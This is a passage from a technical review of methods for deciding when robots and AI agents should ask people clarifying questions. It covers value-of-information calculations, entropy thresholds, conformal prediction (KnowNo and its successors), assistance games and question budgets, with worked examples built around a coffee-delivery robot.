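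The simulated people are a larger concern. In this benchmark, the same LLM plays the person and predicts her answers when REVOIR plans, with almost the same instructions for both roles. The response model is therefore nearly correct by design, whereas the coffee robot can't count on its assumption of 90% accuracy being right. People read the finished conversations from the question-answering test, but nobody has yet used REVOIR with a task of their own.

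REVOIR also has to ask all its questions before it takes any physical action, because it can't yet calculate the value of a question mid-plan. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this puts it at a disadvantage to the other assistants, which could ask as they went along. In the simulated house, an assistant finds out what is in the cupboards only by searching them, and most items have a 30% chance of being missing. If REVOIR discovers that there is no oat milk, it can no longer ask what to use instead. A coffee robot with the same restriction would have to ask before it picked up the cup, and if it then found that she had moved her laptop, it would have to guess.

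## Use a threshold on uncertainty instead

To work out what a question is worth, the coffee robot needs a score for every outcome and a prediction of every answer. A simpler rule is to ask whenever the robot's uncertainty reaches a set threshold. This rule requires only the robot's belief and the threshold.

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, −Σ p log p, summed over all the possibilities. It is zero when the robot is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and in nats if it is natural. A belief of 0.5 in "minds" has an entropy of 1 bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

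### Guessing the dish

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a planner for a robot that helps a person cook without being told which dish she is making. She starts with a vague request, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and then the two take turns. After each of her actions, an LLM sums up the session in one sentence, lists the dishes she might be making, and scores how well each one fits what she has said and done. The robot's belief about the dish comes from these scores. Her words help the robot interpret her actions. For example, if she has asked for a quick Italian dinner and then boils water, she is probably making pasta.

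The cost of interrupting her is highest right after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum, where CommPlan's falls along a curve. If C(t) is the cost at time t and n is the number of dishes on the list, the robot asks when

entropy > C(t) × log n

Suppose the robot gives four dishes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.28 nats, and the maximum for four dishes is log 4, or 1.39 nats, so the robot asks a question when C(t) is below 1.28 / 1.39 = 0.92. If C(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 over ten turns, a robot with this belief waits two turns after its last question before asking another.

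The rule uses the robot's current entropy, not the expected drop in entropy from an answer, although Ghose and colleagues describe it as weighing expected information gain against the burden of interruption. BALI calculates the expected drop only after it has decided to ask, to choose between questions. It therefore asks a question even when none of its questions would separate the remaining dishes.

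Multiplying the cost by log n can also stop the robot from asking just because the LLM lists more dishes. A robot that gives two dishes a probability of 0.5 each is at maximum entropy, so it asks at any cost below 1. If the LLM then adds two far-fetched dishes with probabilities near zero, the entropy barely changes but the maximum doubles. The robot now asks only if the cost is below 0.5, even though it has learned nothing more about the person.

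In simulation, the robot helped with 967 meals drawn from 30 recipes, which took the simulated cook about 23 steps on average. A mistake is a step that the recipe didn't need.

| Robot | Mistakes per meal | Top guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Small LLM picks each action | 13.1 | 56% |
| Large LLM picks each action | 11.4 | 45% |
| Infers the dish from conversation only | 13.4 | 57% |
| Infers the dish from actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
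| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small LLM | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large LLM | 3.1 | 79% |

BALI avoided most of the mistakes without asking any questions. Asking about two questions per meal mainly improved its guesses. The paper also reports that the robot's last wrong guess came 6% to 7% of the way through the meal on average. This is hard to reconcile with the last column, because a robot that made no wrong guesses after that point would be right at least 93% of the time.

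Ghose and colleagues also tested robots that knew all 30 recipes in advance. For one, asking questions raised the share of correct guesses only from 63% to 64%. Another also had a library of ways to cook each recipe and a classifier trained on 300,000 sequences of actions. Asking raised its share from 68% to 95%, with 1.2 questions per meal and no mistakes. Both robots used the same rule for when to ask, so the benefit of asking seems to depend heavily on how well the robot interprets what it sees and hears.

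These experiments compare asking with not asking, rather than comparing BALI's rule with another rule for when to ask, so they can't show that entropy is a good way to choose when to ask. The simulated cooks also never changed their minds or made mistakes. Ghose and colleagues ran three trials with a real robot arm and members of their research group. In one, a participant who wanted "something healthy" had vegetables in front of her, and the robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. She said the bowl, and the robot helped her make a salad. It needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation per step, a wait that a person would probably notice more than the question.

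### Where entropy misleads the coffee robot

Entropy depends only on the belief, while the value of an answer also depends on the payoffs. The two can rank the same situations differently:

| Belief in "minds" | Entropy (bits) | Value of a perfect answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 |

The robot is most uncertain at a probability of 0.5, but at that point it already has good reason to take the long route, which is never disastrous. An answer is most valuable at 0.2, but any entropy threshold that makes the robot ask there also makes it ask at 0.5 and 0.8.

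No threshold fixes this. If an interruption loses 1 point, a question is worth asking for beliefs from about 0.06, where the entropy is 0.34 bits, to 0.75, where it is 0.81 bits. With a threshold of 0.34, the robot also asks between 0.75 and 0.94, where asking loses points. With a threshold of 0.81, it stays silent between 0.06 and 0.25, a range that includes the belief at which asking helps most. Putting a lid on the cup made the question not worth asking, but it doesn't change the entropy.

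A similar mistake is to look for questions whose *answers* are hard to predict. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows why this can fail, using a model in which a person picks one of two answers with probability σ(η + βΔ). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, Δ is how strongly she prefers one option, β is how strongly that preference affects her answer, and η is a bias towards one answer. If she is absorbed in her work and answers at random, β and η are both zero. Her answer then has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but contains no information about her preferences. For small β, the information is roughly proportional to β², so halving β leaves about a quarter of it. An even split between answers may mean that people are indifferent or that they aren't paying attention.

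Entropy works better when the robot's job is to identify something and all wrong guesses are equally bad. Suppose the coffee robot earned 1 point for guessing her preference correctly and 0 otherwise. A perfect answer would then be worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, which rises and falls with the entropy, so a threshold on entropy would be equivalent to a threshold on the answer's value.

With more than two possibilities, entropy tracks the gain from asking less closely. A robot that gives two dishes a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69 nats and gains 0.5 points from learning the truth. If it gives one dish 0.6 and splits the rest evenly over three others, its entropy rises to 1.11 nats but its gain falls to 0.4 points. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) shows that, after a constant shift, negative entropy and the expected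 reward for guessing differ by at most log(e + n − 1) − 1, where n is the number of possibilities. This bound is 0.31 for two possibilities, 0.74 for four and 2.46 for 30 recipes.

### Calibrate the threshold on past cases

With an entropy rule, somebody still has to choose the threshold, and an LLM may be far too sure of itself. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with an LLM. Their system, KnowNo, started a line of work that continues today. It works like this:

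1. The LLM reads the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The LLM answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo records the probability it gives each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which LLMs tend to give lower probabilities.
3. Beforehand, the designers do this for 400 example cases and label the right option in each. A case's score is 1 minus the probability that the LLM gave to the right option, so a high score means that the LLM did badly.
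4. For an error limit of 15%, they sort the scores and take the one at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st smallest.
5. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The reasoning behind step 4 is that if a new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 401 positions in the ranking. It therefore lands among the lowest 341 with probability 341/401, just over 85%. When it does, the LLM has given the right option a probability of at least 0.28, so that option is kept.

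Suppose the coffee robot's LLM gives the short route a 0.7 probability of being right and the long route 0.3. KnowNo keeps both routes as options, so the robot asks. At 0.75 and 0.25, KnowNo keeps only the short route, and the robot goes past the laptop without asking. But with those probabilities, the short route is worth 5 points on average and the long one 6, and a perfect answer would add 3. With two options, KnowNo's rule is an entropy threshold, here at 0.86 bits. The designer can use calibration to choose the threshold, but that doesn't make the rule depend on how bad a mistake would be.

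### What KnowNo guarantees

The 85% is an average over every set of 400 cases that the designers might have collected, as well as over new cases. They have only one such set, and it may be unrepresentative. If they use the 341st score, about one set in a hundred would produce a robot whose options include the right one less than 81% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore use a higher score, so that at least 99% of possible sets lead to 85% or better. With 400 cases, this is the 357th score. The higher score lets the robot keep more options, so it asks more often.

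When tasks have several steps, each case is a whole task, and its score comes from the step where the LLM gave the right option the lowest probability. The 85% then applies to getting every step right, which is a stronger guarantee than getting each step right 85% of the time.

The guarantee doesn't require the LLM's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the robot just asks more. In the kitchen tests, the older model GPT-3.5 led to questions in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L, for about the same share of correct plans. To get from "the right option is in the set" to "the robot does the right thing", though, Ren and colleagues need several assumptions:

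- New cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, independently of each other.
- The description given to the LLM contains everything relevant in the scene.
- The person answers faithfully and correctly.
- The robot can physically do whatever the plan says.

If people answer wrongly 10% of the time and the robot asks in 67% of cases, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to about 78%. The last assumption failed in Ren and colleagues' experiments. They compared KnowNo with a simpler robot that adds options to a list, most probable first, until their total probability passes a set level. They tuned that level so that the simpler robot matched KnowNo's share of correct plans.

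| Task and target | Robot | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Adds up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Adds up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

In the kitchen, KnowNo planned correctly often enough to meet its target but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. When sorting toys, it asked at least once in 92% of trials, even though each trial involved only three toys. Ren and colleagues aim to minimise the average number of options shown to the person, which doesn't necessarily minimise interruptions, since a question with two options interrupts her as much as one with four.

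### Asking at the wrong times

A robot that always asked would easily satisfy KnowNo's guarantee, so satisfying it doesn't show that a robot asks only when an instruction is ambiguous. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. Each pair has a clear version ("pour it into a ceramic mug") and an ambiguous one ("pour it into a mug", with several mugs around). Some of the ambiguities concern personal preferences, and the robot should ask about those. It should usually settle others by common sense, such as whether to wash the salad.

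KnowNo and two other conformal methods did badly. Depending on the LLM, the robot tended to ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing. The best method kept more options for the ambiguous version of a task than for the clear one in only 44% of pairs. A much simpler method, in which the LLM names one action and labels it "certain" or "uncertain", identified the intended action more often in most cases. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated KnowNo's original test, it succeeded 79% of the time, but it asked for help 80% of the time, and the tasks involved only a few objects and a single step. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so newer LLMs may do better.

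Several successors try to get better probabilities out of the LLM before calibrating. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the LLM reason about the ambiguity first. At the same target success rate, it kept fewer options than KnowNo and asked fewer unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps KnowNo's calibration over whole tasks but fine-tunes the LLM to work with it. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a chatbot that keeps asking for clarification until an LLM's ambiguity rating for the user's question meets a calibrated threshold. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the question is unambiguous when the chatbot answers. Raising that probability makes the chatbot ask more clarifying questions.

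None of this helps if conditions change after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect when a robot is failing, warns that successive measurements from a real robot depend on each other, and that worn parts, drifting sensors and different operators shift the data. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed how precisely eight small language models stored their weights and how randomly they chose words. Tests done only under the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under the new ones. A designer who calibrates the coffee robot in one office and then moves it to another, or compresses its LLM to save memory, needs to collect new cases. Labelling Ren and colleagues' 400 cases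 took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

### Act, ask or learn

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot arm has a learned controller that can produce different movements for the same scene, and the robot samples ten. A *world model*, a network trained to predict what the cameras will see, simulates the result of each movement. A *vision-language model* (VLM), which handles images as well as text, describes each result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The robot then uses a conformal threshold to choose between these descriptions and "none of the above".

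What it does next depends on which options survive:

- If only one movement survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, it asks the person what she meant and tries again with her answer.
- If only "none of the above" survives, it asks her to take over the controls, and later learns from her corrections.

A VLM asked directly for probabilities tends to be overconfident. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the person might want, estimate how likely each possibility is, and judge the movements under each one. In effect, this gives the robot a belief over θ. Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the VLM gives the right-hand hole a high probability. When it first lists the possibility that the person is left-handed, it gives some probability to "none of the above".

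This method also changes the score. If two options are acceptable, KnowNo guarantees only that it will keep at least one, whereas this method is designed to keep both. That suits a robot learning about values, because the person sees both options instead of only the one the robot found more probable.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the method on 80 cases, with a 15% error limit, and tested it on 40. In one task, the robot had to put a cup into one of two bins:

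| Robot | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 35% | 35% |
| With an uncalibrated VLM | 80% | 50% |
| With calibration and questions | 85% | 65% |
| After also learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gain from 80% to 85% is one trial and the gain from 50% to 65% is three. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, which makes the test easier than following instructions from a new person who phrases things in her own way.

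The robot needed less physical help than it did under two alternative methods. In the cup task, a person controlled the robot for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when the person decided when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one time step of help. The controller copies can disagree about how to grip the cup even when every grip would work, so disagreement between movements is a poor reason to ask for help.

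The guarantee now depends on the world model and the descriptions being correct. Yuan and colleagues found that contact between objects was harder to predict, and success was slightly lower in a task that involved fitting a block into a hole. They also recalibrate after each round of learning, because learning changes the movements the controller proposes.

### When a threshold is the better choice

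A threshold makes sense when nobody can write down the payoffs, or when all mistakes are about equally bad. It also needs much less computation because it uses only the current probabilities, whereas REVOIR has to simulate the person's answers before deciding whether to ask.

Conformal prediction also helps designers who distrust their LLM's probabilities but can collect labelled cases, because it gives them an error rate that they can state in advance and check. If a value calculation uses a wrong response model, the result doesn't reveal the mistake. For the coffee robot, though, the overall error rate could be 15% while the rate is much higher among the people who mind, who are the minority and have the most to lose.

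If the payoffs are known and the same situation keeps coming up, the designer can do the value calculation once and store the result. The coffee robot would only have to store two numbers and ask when its belief falls between them. This takes as little computation as applying an entropy threshold, and the designer only has to recalculate the numbers when something changes, such as the cup getting a lid.

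## Choose the moment to ask

The last two sections compared asking now with acting now. Often a robot can also start the task and ask later. The coffee robot's two routes share a corridor until a fork, so it doesn't have to choose a route until then and can ask the woman at any point on the way.

### Wait for the fork

Suppose again that her answers are always right and the robot loses 1 point for asking a question. If the robot asks before it sets off, it can expect 8.8 − 1 = 7.8 points.

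If the robot drives to the fork before asking, she may reveal her preference unprompted, by waving it through or telling it to go round. Suppose she does this with probability 0.5, whichever preference she has, and otherwise stays at her desk, where the robot can still ask her. Waiting then yields an expected 0.5 × 8.8 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 8.3 points, because half the time the robot learns her preference without asking, and the rest of the time it is no worse off for having waited.

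But she may leave for a meeting. Suppose she reveals her preference with probability 0.5, leaves without revealing it with probability 0.4, and stays but says nothing with probability 0.1. If she leaves, the robot has to take the long route for 6 points. Waiting then yields an expected 0.5 × 8.8 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 7.8 = 7.58 points, so the robot should ask before it sets off.

By waiting, the robot saves 1 point whenever she volunteers the answer and loses 1.8 points whenever she leaves. If a question costs c points, waiting is better when

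P(reveals) × c > P(leaves) × (2.8 − c)

If the penalty for asking is 1, the robot should wait only if she is at least 1.8 times as likely to reveal her preference as to leave. If the penalty is 2, the robot should wait even in the second case, because 0.5 × 2 = 1 is more than 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. All else equal, a robot should ask questions with a small penalty early and put off those with a large one.

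This assumes that waiting loses no points, which is reasonable here because the robot has to cross the corridor anyway. If waiting meant standing still while the coffee cooled, and this lost more than half a point, the robot should ask at once in the first case too.

It also assumes that her silence is uninformative. Suppose a person who minds has a 90% chance of telling the robot to go round, and a person who doesn't mind never says anything. If she is still silent at the fork, the robot's belief that she minds falls to 0.04. A perfect answer is then worth only 0.66 points, so the robot takes the short route without asking. Provided she has noticed it coming, the robot averages 8.32 points over the two cases, where she speaks or stays silent, and never interrupts anyone.

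### Look further ahead

A one-step calculation like REVOIR's compares acting now with asking now and then acting. For the coffee robot, acting now has a value of 6 and asking first has a value of 7.8, so the robot asks before it sets off. That is right if she may leave for a meeting. If she will stay, the robot should ask later, but the calculation gives the same result because it leaves out the option of waiting.

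To calculate the value of waiting, the robot has to plan backwards from the fork. Suppose the robot is ten seconds from the fork, and in each second she reveals her preference with probability 0.1 and leaves with probability 0.02. At the fork, asking is worth 7.8. One second earlier, waiting is worth 0.1 × 8.8 + 0.02 × 6 + 0.88 × 7.8 = 7.86. Two seconds before the fork, waiting is worth 7.92, and ten seconds before, it is worth 8.18. Each second adds little, but all ten together add about 0.4 points.

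Looking ahead also helps when the penalty for interrupting changes. If she is on the phone, a question might carry a penalty of 3 points. Asking now would then yield 5.8, less than the 6 for going the long way round, so a robot that looks only one step ahead takes the long way. If she will have hung up by the time the robot reaches the fork, it can ask there and expect 7.8. The penalty can also rise. CommPlan penalises repeated messages, so asking a question now raises the penalty for the next one for a few seconds.

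A one-step calculation can also miss a question that is useful only when followed by another. Suppose two people sit along the short route, each with an independent 0.3 probability of minding. The short route gives 10 points if neither minds and −10 otherwise, so it averages −0.2. If the robot asks the first person and she doesn't mind, the short route still averages only 4, so the robot takes the long route whatever she says. A one-step calculation therefore gives the question a value of zero. But if the robot plans to ask the second person whenever the first doesn't mind, it expects 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × 6 = 7.96 points, minus an average of 1.7 for the questions. That leaves 6.26, slightly more than the 6 points from taking the long route without asking.

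### Ask once and use the answer again

Suppose the robot loses 5 points if it asks a question while she is giving a presentation. A perfect answer is worth 2.8 points on one trip, so the robot shouldn't ask. If it will bring her coffee twice, the same answer is worth 5.6 points, and asking gains 0.6 points overall. A robot that plans each trip separately will decide each morning not to ask, however many mornings there are.

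This works only if the answer stays true. Suppose the office has shared desks, and with probability k a different person is sitting there on the second trip. That person also minds with probability 0.3. After hearing "I don't mind" on the first trip, the robot believes there is a 0.3k probability that the person there on the second trip will mind, which makes the short route worth 10 − 6k. The answer is then worth 0.7 × (4 − 6k) = 2.8 − 4.2k on that trip. With the 2.8 from the first trip, the total is above 5 only when k is below one seventh, so the question isn't worth asking if a new person is any more likely than that.

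### Make the crust first

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case for letting a robot learn while it acts by comparing two designs. In *reward learning*, one module estimates what the person wants (θ) and a second module acts on that estimate. In *assistance*, a single planner does both, and can learn about θ at any point in the task as one more way to earn reward.

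Shah used one of the paper's examples to explain the difference on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess will probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for her to come home, and then ask which filling she wants.

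Suppose Alice gets home at six, and the crust and the rest of the pie each take an hour to make. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can't start until six, so the pie is ready at eight. The assistive robot starts the crust at five and has the pie ready at seven. If either robot had to choose the filling without asking and had no idea of her taste, it would get the filling right a third of the time.

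Reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance in which the robot first only communicates and then only acts. An optimal assistant without that restriction can still choose to learn everything before acting, so it does at least as well.

Even if the two modules took turns, with the robot going back to learning whenever it got stuck, the acting module wouldn't plan for answers it hadn't received yet. Taking turns would work for the pie, since every pie starts with a crust. But suppose the coffee robot can reach the long route slightly faster by avoiding the fork. At a belief of 0.3, the long route looks best, so the acting module takes the faster way and never reaches the place where asking would have helped. A planner that accounts for what the robot could learn at the fork would accept the small detour.

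The second benefit Shah describes is that the robot asks only about what matters for its future actions. A new household robot that tries to learn all of θ might sensibly ask when its owner likes to eat dinner. It might then ask what colour she would paint the house, and where she would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions are about her preferences, but the last is silly because the situation is very unlikely to arise, which only the part of the robot that plans its actions can predict.

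The same reasoning applies to the coffee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the woman will ever order one. On the robot's first day in the office, a perfect answer about her laptop is worth 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 points, but asking takes away 1 point, so the expected loss is 0.72. If the robot waits to ask until she orders, it has a 10% chance of gaining 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 points, which is an expected gain of 0.18.

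Finally, an assistive robot can learn from a person while she is still doing a task. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner would have to watch her bake a whole pie before it could help with the next one.

Shah was clear that the paper is about what an optimal assistant would do, and doesn't explain how to build one.

### A builder that only watches

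The pie has three possible fillings, but *AssistanceZero* tackles an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The human and the assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the human can see the plan. The team gains a point for each block that either player correctly places or removes, and loses a point for each mistake.

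The paper relies on a result from Shah and colleagues that finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a POMDP if the human's way of playing is fixed. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, can often handle POMDPs that are too large for exact methods, but it failed here. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong and lose points, so PPO learned to build little or nothing.

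AssistanceZero, the paper's own algorithm, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the human's next actions and the rewards. The algorithm then uses these predictions to plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves before choosing one. The table shows the results over 1,000 games with a simulated human, on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

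| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

When the researchers switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well and built 27.3% of the house. This suggests that robots with only a fraction of a second to decide could do most of their looking ahead during training.

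Real people also needed significantly fewer actions to build their houses with this assistant than without one. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The assistant can't ask questions, though. It can move, place a block, remove a block or do nothing, so it learns from watching the person and from their corrections. In one game it built the walls too tall. When the person removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. It can also begin with jobs such as digging out the foundation, which depend much less on the plan than the final decorations do.

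A wrong block in this game lowers the score by one point and takes one action to remove, so the assistant loses little by trying something and waiting for a correction. The experiments therefore don't show when an assistant would choose to ask. They do show that assistance games with enormous numbers of goals can be solved well enough to help people. The difficulty of solving such games had been the main reason to doubt that the approach would scale.

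Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, also study an assistant that sees only the person's actions, in their case over repeated interactions. They measure its *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the two have collected and what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have collected, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting.

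### When the answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value for AI agents that do office and programming tasks on a computer. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the agent needed when it had full instructions. The message read like an afterthought from the user ("By the way, I should have mentioned..."). The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measures the value of the information separately from the agents' skill at noticing that they need it.

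For comparison, the agents also did each task with full instructions and with the information missing throughout. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each attempted every version of a task three times. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that involve 6 to 20 actions with software tools. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

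| Missing | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The table only partly supports Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the task, while information about the input stays useful until about halfway. At 30% of the way through, learning the goal still brings a quarter of the benefit of knowing it from the start (0.10 out of 0.40), compared with an eighth for the input (0.03 out of 0.24). Relative to its starting value, then, information about the input lost value at least as fast. These tasks are also so short that the 10% mark falls on the first or second action, so the steep early drop mostly reflects the difference between learning the goal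 at the start and learning it a few steps in.

They also say that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none, but this wasn't true in every case. Supplying inputs 90% of the way through did lower the success rate, from 0.33 to 0.25. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, telling the agent about a missing rule at the same point gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for never telling it.

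They explain this by suggesting that an agent gradually commits itself. They propose that the value of learning the missing information at time t is at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the fraction of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on that information. But if the first action depends on the goal, C(t) is already 1 after that action, so by the formula learning the goal is now worthless. The 0.78 in the table contradicts this. It would make more sense to count the dependent actions as a share of the whole task, and to count only those the agent can't undo.

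With that change, the idea carries over to robots quite well. Nothing the coffee robot does before the fork depends on whether she minds, so the answer is just as useful at the fork as it would have been earlier. After the fork, the answer becomes less useful as the robot moves on, because it would have further to reverse. Once coffee has spilled into the keyboard, the answer can no longer help on this trip. The pie robot can make the crust without committing to anything, but adding the filling commits it almost completely. A designer can look for the points in a task where the robot becomes committed and have it ask before it reaches them.

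The percentages don't carry over to robots, whose point of commitment might come at 5% of the task or at 95%. These agents also received accurate information, with no penalty for asking, from a user who was always available, so the experiment leaves out the burden of interrupting a person and the risk that she leaves the room. Unlike a software agent, a robot can see its user, so it may learn something by watching her while it waits.

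In a separate test, three of the models could ask at any point, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the MCP-Atlas results, a clarification had lost most of its benefit by halfway, although the separate test used longer tasks from a simulated company. Newer models may time their questions better.

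### A limited number of questions

So far each question has had a price. Designers can instead give a robot a fixed number of questions and leave it to decide when to use them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, do this for a simulated household robot that helps the same or different people over several days. Each day has 12 steps, one per hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. At each step, the robot:

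1. guesses what the person intends to do, and may ask her about it
2. guesses which task she needs help with, and may ask about that too
3. acts, then stores what it saw, asked, heard and did for later steps and later days.

Every question reduces the remaining budget by one, and when the budget reaches zero the robot has to act on its guesses.

When a robot has a budget of questions, asking one now means giving up what it could have gained by saving it. Suppose the coffee robot has one question left and there is no penalty for asking. The woman has just glanced at her laptop, so a perfect answer from her is worth 1.12 points. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that somebody else will order coffee later, and that the robot's belief about that person is 0.3, which makes a perfect answer from them worth 2.8 points. Saving the question is then worth 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 points, so the robot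 should save it. If no more orders are coming, saving the question gains nothing, so the robot should ask even if the answer is worth almost nothing. A budget alone therefore doesn't prevent needless questions. The designer also has to penalize each question, as He and colleagues do when they train their main version of the robot by reinforcement learning.

They score robots by *clarification utility*, the number of steps at which the robot helped correctly, divided by the total number of steps plus the number of questions it asked. A robot that is right at 6 of 12 steps without asking scores 0.5. If asking four questions raises this to 8 correct steps, it scores 8/(12 + 4), which is also 0.5.

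One more question raises the score only if it adds more correct steps, on average, than the current score. A robot that scores 0.5 should ask when an answer would raise its chance of being right by more than 50 percentage points, and a robot that scores 0.75 needs a rise of more than 75 points. The better the robot already is, the more an answer must help to justify the question, even though the interruption annoys the person just as much. The score also counts every mistake equally, so it has the same weakness as an entropy threshold when some mistakes are much worse than others.

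He and colleagues tested PACT in five simulated homes with ten simulated people, each with their own traits and routines. They report that it improved accuracy and clarification utility compared with robots that never asked. Asking also made the robot's guesses about people's intentions more stable, especially when the person or the home changed from day to day. This makes sense because the robot's stored history is less useful when it meets somebody new. But the questions are about what a person is doing and needs at the moment, so the answers go out of date sooner than answers about the person's values would.

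### When a stuck robot should call for help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn from experience when to ask. The robot explores unknown terrain while a remote operator looks after it, and sometimes it gets stuck or keeps revisiting the same area. The operator can then place a waypoint on the map to guide it out. The robot knows its goal, which is to explore as much ground as possible, but it doesn't know its own ability or the operator's.

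At each moment the robot either carries on or sends an alert. Jiang and colleagues trained this choice by reinforcement learning on records of 134 simulated missions, together with two predictions: how much progress the robot will make alone, and how much it will make if the operator steps in. Alerts were most common when predicted progress was low without the operator and high with the operator's help. This pattern fits a value calculation in which the value of help is the difference between the two predictions.

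The training reward has no penalty for the time the operator spends helping. An alert that leads to help and progress earns between 6 and 11 points, while a step of progress without help earns 1. The trained robot still sent fewer alerts than a robot with fixed rules, although this reward would seem to encourage too many.

Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, in random order. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had found. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

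| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by the operator | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The differences between the learned alerts and the fixed rules are all statistically significant, but operators didn't trust the robot with learned alerts significantly more, or find its alerts more useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed rules are easy to understand because they respond to things the operator can see, such as the robot standing still.

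People reported the heaviest workload with the robot that never interrupted them, because they had to keep checking on it while they did their other job. The models in this report penalize the robot for each question but not for staying silent. If the woman at the desk has to keep checking on a quiet robot with a full cup, a well-timed question may save her more attention than it takes.

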